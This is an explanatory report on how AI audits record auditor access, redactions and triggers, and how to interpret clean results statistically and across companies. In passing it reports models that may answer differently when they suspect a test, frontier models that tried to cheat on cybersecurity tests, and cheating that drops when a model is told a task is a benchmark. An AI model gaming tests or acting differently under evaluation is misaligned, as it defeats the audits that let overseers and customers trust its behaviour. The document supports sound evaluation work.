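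The audit lasts 20 working days. At first the auditor can query the model and read its chain of thought. On day 7 the developer replaces the first release candidate with a second, which it later sells.

| Field | Men and women | Tests and ordinary use | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Candidate 1, then every query again on candidate 2 | Candidate 2 | Data for candidate 2 |
| Components | Answers and chain of thought, seen | Activations from two layers, used through an interface that returned only classifier scores | Fine-tuning examples, searched in a secure room; nothing held |
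| Safeguards | On, as in the product | On | Not applicable |
| Queries | 4,000 pairs of claims on each candidate | 3,000 claims, each with and without signs of a test | 50,000 policy numbers, searched for exact matches |
| Time | Days 1–6 and day 8 | Days 9–15 | Days 10–12 |
| Selection of data | Auditor wrote the claims from the insurer's past cases | Auditor wrote the claims; developer chose the layers | Developer supplied the file and described how it made it |
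| Trigger | None needed | Model wrote that it might be in a test in 9 percent of answers; the threshold was 5 percent | Agreed before testing, because answers can't settle the question |
| Requests | None | Four layers requested, two granted | Fine-tuning data granted; pre-training data refused |
| Redactions | None | Position of the two layers | Names of the developer's data suppliers |
| Conclusion | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Disclaimer |

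On candidate 2, the model recommends payment for 71.2 percent of the men's claims and 70.6 percent of the women's. The 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about 0.6 points in favour of women to 1.8 points in favour of men. The whole interval is within the developer's 2-point limit, so the auditor can state a positive opinion for claims like the insurer's past cases, without needing to look inside the model.

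On the developer's statement about tests, the auditor finds that recommendations differ by only 0.3 points between the two versions of the claims. The auditor also uses a classifier to estimate from the activations whether the model suspects a test, and these estimates don't predict the model's recommendations. The auditor writes that nothing has come to its attention to suggest that the model recommends differently under test. It doesn't give a positive opinion because it saw only two layers, which the developer chose, and because the model may have taken even the ordinary versions for tests.

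The statement about training data depends partly on a search that the developer runs for the auditor. On day 2 the auditor asks to search all the data. On day 4 the developer opens the fine-tuning examples but refuses access to the much larger pre-training set, citing contracts with its suppliers, and offers to run the same search there. The auditor appeals on day 5, and on day 8 the panel upholds the refusal. The developer then reports that its search found no matches.

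The auditor finds no matches in the fine-tuning examples and reports this as a fact. But it has seen only a small part of the data and has only the developer's word for the rest. Matching files could still be almost anywhere in the dataset, so the auditor gives no conclusion on the statement. If the developer had held back only one small source out of twelve, the auditor could have given a qualified conclusion, agreeing with the statement except for the source it couldn't search.

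A report that described all this as "a 20-day audit with grey-box access" would be accurate under several published definitions. But the insurer would not learn from it that the first conclusion is the strongest, or that nobody outside the developer had searched most of the training data.

### How METR described OpenAI's redactions

METR put a "redaction summary statement" on the first page of its report about the Hugging Face incident. In it, METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

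The statement rests on an agreement about what METR could disclose. OpenAI accepted from the start that METR could describe the broad scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. When it did, the two organisations looked for wording to tell readers about the removal. The summary statement covers the cases where they couldn't find any. In it, METR indicates whether it believes OpenAI removed something important that the report doesn't acknowledge. If that had happened, METR could have changed the statement to warn readers without revealing what was removed.

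In the report, METR marks redactions where they occur. Its private version for OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30. METR paraphrased others in curly brackets and put angle brackets around any words whose meaning it wasn't sure of. It left out one passage that was not among the 30 because it didn't understand the passage well enough to paraphrase it.

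One redaction affects the estimate of how much of the agents' activity was missing because their computing environments had reset. A simple calculation gave 7.5 percent. The investigators thought this was too high and settled on 3 to 4 percent, but OpenAI removed their reasons from the report to protect its intellectual property. Readers therefore have to trust METR's decision to halve the estimate. They do know that the reasons were removed, and they can see that even 7.5 percent wouldn't overturn the main findings.

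The statement is limited because it depends on METR's own view of what was important and covers only what OpenAI removed from the report. For information that OpenAI never supplied, a reader has to turn to the timeline, where METR records that it sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for further data on 13 August and that OpenAI agreed the next day to provide most of it. The timeline doesn't itemise the rest, which a field for requests in the audit report would do.

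METR also discloses that it edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on matters other than secrets. Such comments can soften a report without removing any facts, so an auditor should record them separately from redactions.

### Secrets and attackers

A developer may object that a record this detailed would give away its secrets and help people attack its models, and some entries could. A rival can learn something about the model's design from the position of a useful layer. An attacker can learn how long to persist from the number of attempts an auditor needed to defeat a safeguard. If the record shows that nobody searched the training data for backdoors, someone who planted one learns that it has probably survived.

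ISED suggests different levels of detail for different readers. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments may see more under controls, and the developer may need everything, including the vulnerabilities. ISED would withhold hazardous test questions, successful attack methods and any test set that developers could train on. As a safeguard for readers, McCaslin and colleagues propose that an independent body see any sensitive details a report omits and contribute a statement to the report.

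When an entry in the access record is too sensitive to publish, the auditor can usually make it less specific instead of deleting it. For most readers, "two hidden layers" is as useful as the layers' exact positions. "Fewer than 1,000 attempts" shows that a safeguard is weak and gives an attacker little help. The public version should keep every field, even if the auditor writes only that the value is withheld and who has seen it. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the auditor withheld the value or never recorded it.

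The list of things nobody examined is harder to state vaguely. It may help attackers, but it also helps customers, who would otherwise assume that the auditor had checked those things. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories accept time-limited redactions for security, and one would be reasonable here if a further audit will soon examine what this one didn't. A permanent redaction would protect the developer's reputation more than its customers. In Illinois, no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, so the contract would also have to name someone who receives the full record.

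Publishing the trigger thresholds gives the developer no new way to cheat, because it agreed to them and already knows what they are. Only the test questions behind the thresholds need to stay secret.

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that fuller reporting would burden auditors who are already short of time and money, especially small organisations. But when an audit uses only queries, most of the fields take one line each. In an audit with deeper access, the developer's security logs should already contain the dates, the components and the number of queries, so the auditor can copy them.

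Staufer and colleagues raise a more difficult problem, which is that readers can't easily verify what an auditor discloses. OpenAI assured METR that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction, but it couldn't prove there was none. As a partial remedy, the developer and the auditor could both sign the record before publication and note any entry on which they disagree. The developer could use its access logs to expose a false entry by the auditor, and the auditor could use its notes and correspondence to expose one by the developer. These checks would fail if the two colluded to mislead the public, so a regulator would also need the right to inspect the logs.

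## How to read and compare results from different stages

A reader who knows what access an auditor had still has to decide how much weight to give the result. A result is easiest to overrate when the auditor found nothing.

### What a clean result supports

The limit of 3/n in the hospital example comes from the statistical rule of three. After n clean answers, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. If a model fails on a share p of some kind of input, the probability that n independent queries of that kind all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with a seminal 1983 discussion of why zero observed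 events doesn't mean zero risk.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to public safety benchmarks. A clean run on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set, puts the rate of harmful answers below 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. This is good evidence against a common fault, because a model that failed 1 percent of the time would pass all 520 prompts only about once in 200 runs. But a model that failed once in 10,000 prompts would pass them all 95 percent of the time, so a clean run gives very little evidence about faults that rare.

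The queries also have to be independent. Benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them tends to refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57 percent to roughly 2 percent. Kaur counts an expert's 100 messages as one trial if each builds on the model's last reply.

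Developers count their trials differently. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results that several of them published. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic and Google counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each task for Anthropic and between 5 and 30 for Google. None of these counts can be used directly as n in the rule. Making too few attempts per prompt causes a different problem, because a model may refuse a request several times and then comply. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that asking each question once or a few times substantially understated the risk of failure.

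An attacker can also keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests that divide a dangerous task into ordered steps and start an AI agent at each one. In one example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support the claim, at 97.5 percent confidence, that it has at most a 1 percent chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the results support that claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points, which the test doesn't check.

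Clean answers, however many, don't limit how often the model could fail on kinds of input the auditor didn't sample. If the auditor of the hospital model sends 30,000 questions in English, the result doesn't show how the model responds to patients who write in Spanish, unless there is another reason to think it treats both languages alike. Kaur found that prompts within two well-known benchmarks resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 messages from real users. Those messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks match real attacks.

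### Why the auditor looked deeper

Deep tests miss fewer defects than queries do, but a clean result from them is not always more reassuring, because that also depends on how suspect the model was beforehand.

This example applies the illustrative rates from the earlier example of 1,000 models to 10,000 models. Five percent of the models have a defect. Queries flag 60 percent of defective models and 5 percent of sound ones, and deep tests catch 90 percent of defective models. This example also assumes that deep tests wrongly flag 2 percent of sound models.

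When the auditor uses queries, 200 of the 500 defective models and 9,025 of the 9,500 sound ones pass, so a model that passes has a 2.2 percent chance of being defective (200 out of 9,225). If the auditor runs the deep tests on every model without prior suspicion, 50 defective models and 9,310 sound ones pass, and the chance falls to 0.5 percent.

Under a defect trigger, the auditor opens only the 775 models that queries flagged, of which 300 are defective. The deep tests clear 30 of those and about 466 of the sound ones. A model escalated on suspicion and then cleared therefore has a 6.1 percent chance of being defective. The deep tests greatly reduced that chance, but it started much higher, at 39 percent.

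| What happened to the model | Chance that it has the defect |
|---|---|
| Queries cleared it, and the audit ended | 2.2% |
| Deep tests cleared it, with no earlier queries | 0.5% |
| Queries cleared it, then a random draw opened it and deep tests cleared it | 0.2% |
| Queries flagged it, then deep tests cleared it | 6.1% |

The audit record has an entry for triggers because readers need to know why access widened. Deeper access does not by itself mean a safer model. An insurer might well prefer a model "cleared with weight access" to one "cleared on queries". That preference is sound if the contract gave weight access to every model of that class. But if suspicion prompted the weight access, the model cleared with it is nearly three times as likely as the other to have the defect.

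A developer could fairly complain that most of the flagged models were sound, and the remedy is another test. If the model also passes a second, independent deep test, the chance of a defect drops from 6.1 percent to about 0.7 percent.

Earlier suspicion also makes a positive result more convincing. If queries and then deep tests flag a model, it has a 97 percent chance of being defective, compared with 70 percent if deep tests flag it without earlier suspicion.

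Like the earlier calculations, these assume that the two tests miss defects independently. They also assume that the tests' false alarms are independent. If instead queries miss all 50 defects that the deep tests miss, every model that was escalated and cleared is sound. If all 50 are in models that queries flagged, the 6.1 percent becomes 9.7 percent.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

Each stage of an audit adds a chance of finding a defect, but also of raising a false alarm. If a sound model goes through four independent tests, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one of them flags it is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. This matters when a single alarm counts as a finding or opens the next stage. Requiring a later test to confirm an earlier alarm makes false alarms rarer. In the example above, only 1 sound model in 1,000 is flagged by both queries and deep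 tests.

Checking the same sample repeatedly as it grows has a similar effect. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), an analyst tests a fair coin after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, using the usual 5 percent threshold each time. In 16.5 percent of runs, the analyst wrongly concludes that the coin is biased. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a false alarm eventually becomes certain if there is no limit on the number of checks.

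Fixing thresholds beforehand prevents the auditor from moving them after seeing the data. That alone doesn't reduce the 19 percent figure, which already assumes fixed thresholds.

The parties can keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5 percent across four stages by **splitting an error budget**, allowing each stage 1.25 percent. This works even if the tests are not independent, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. If nobody knows how many stages there will be, the allowance can start at 2.5 percent and halve at each stage, and the total will never exceed 5 percent. But the fourth stage then has only about 0.3 percent, so its tests need much stronger evidence when evidence has become harder to get. Parties who expect a deep stage may prefer to save a larger share for it.

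**Methods valid under continuous monitoring** let the auditor check after every result. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, developed one for fairness audits. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on which of two groups a model will favour in the next pair of decisions. After each pair, the auditor's wealth becomes:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (Y₁ − Y₀))

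Y₁ and Y₀ are the model's decisions for the two groups, such as 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. The auditor chooses the bet λ, between −½ and ½, before seeing the decisions. If the model treats the groups alike on average, no betting strategy can make money on average, and the chance that the dollar ever grows to 1/α is at most α. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5 percent, the auditor can stop and report unfairness as soon as the dollar reaches $20. With λ at ½, eight pairs in a row in which only the first group gets the loan would be enough, because the dollar would grow to 1.5⁸, or about $25.60.

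Chugg and colleagues tried this on credit, census and insurance data. At any given false-alarm rate, betting almost always detected unfairness sooner than repeated conventional tests, including those with the halving budget. In the coin simulation, a related method raised a false alarm in 3.1 percent of runs.

An auditor may also monitor many things, such as a medical model's performance in 20 hospital departments. The standard correction, which Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) examine in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, raises the threshold for each department from $20 to $400. If the departments' data are independent, the auditor can instead multiply their winnings. Twenty departments with only $1.20 each give a product of about $38, which passes the original $20 threshold. Multiplying works well when a fault is widespread but poorly when it is confined to one department,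 so Bharti and colleagues also propose a test that balances the two approaches.

All these methods limit false accusations, but they don't stop an auditor from clearing a faulty model. Zhou and colleagues show that clearing a model early is especially hard to justify. In their framework, the parties first agree how much testing the auditor may need to find a fault. Until the auditor has done that much, a method with a 5 percent error limit can certify a pass no more than 5 percent of the time, even for a sound model. This supports setting a minimum amount of testing in the contract. In their experiments, weak testing strategies often passed models with a simulated fault. Each pass was correct about that audit, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the model was sound.

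### Comparing companies and years

Suppose two companies' models have the same 5 percent defect rate, but one company permits staged audits with a defect trigger and the other gives auditors deep access from the start. With the test accuracy in the earlier example, auditors would report defects in 2.8 percent of the first company's models and 6.4 percent of the second's. The more open company would look more than twice as bad, so a ranking based on these figures would reward companies for refusing access. If a company switched from the first arrangement to the second, its models would seem to have deteriorated within a year.

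Auditors' access varies between real audits. In early 2025, METR evaluated two DeepSeek models without the company's involvement, but partnered with OpenAI on GPT-4.5 and Anthropic on Claude 3.7. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its access to models and company information for that year's risk report as "unprecedented". If METR's findings became more worrying between the two years, the models may have become riskier, or METR may have been able to see more.

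OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025. OpenAI (2025) warned against exact comparisons because it knew its own models better and had different access to them. Some of its tests replayed conversations that people had designed to defeat particular models, so those tests could have missed weaknesses specific to Claude.

Equal access isn't enough for a fair comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the success rates of attacks can be compared only if they describe the same quantity and measure it accurately. An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so a success rate for single tries can't be compared with one that counts any success in 392 tries. Grading errors can also create a false difference. In one of their examples, two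 systems each comply with half of the harmful requests, and an automated grader is 80 percent accurate on both. The grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured success rates average 60 percent for one and 46 percent for the other.

To compare models fairly, the auditor needs to run a common baseline on every model at the same level of access. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that the baseline should also fix the number of queries and the computing power, since either can sometimes make up for less access. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. It allows prompts to vary when the aim is to find each model's best performance, as long as the evaluator documents every change. In that case, the auditor should spend similar effort on each model,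 or the best-studied one will look the most capable.

Some recent work comes close to this. AISI measured how often five models from different developers tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five did, with a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR got access to the most capable internal models at all four companies, including the raw chain of thought.

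Small differences on a baseline rarely justify a ranking. Kaur calculates that an auditor needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a failure rate of 1 percent and one of 0.5 percent. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23 percent.

The auditor should report findings from deeper access separately, with the reason for that access, and leave the baseline score unchanged. A backdoor in a model's weights is a good reason not to use that model, whatever its baseline score. But if another model's developer refused deeper access, the auditor should enter "not examined" for that model, because readers could mistake a blank for a clean result.

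The same baseline may catch a larger share of the defects in one model than in another. When peralice told Claude Fable 5.2 that a task was part of a benchmark, its cheating fell far more than Fable 5.1's did, so a task that both models recognised as a test would exaggerate the improvement between them. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the fault. If each developer supplied a version of its model with a planted defect, the auditor could estimate how often the baseline catches that defect in each. Eight detections would suggest about 10 defects if the baseline catches 80 percent of them, but about 20 if it catches 40 percent. This correction is rough, because planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones.

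To compare results across years, the auditor can run the current baseline on last year's model as well as this year's. This requires the developer to keep the old model available, and the parties can write that requirement into the contract.
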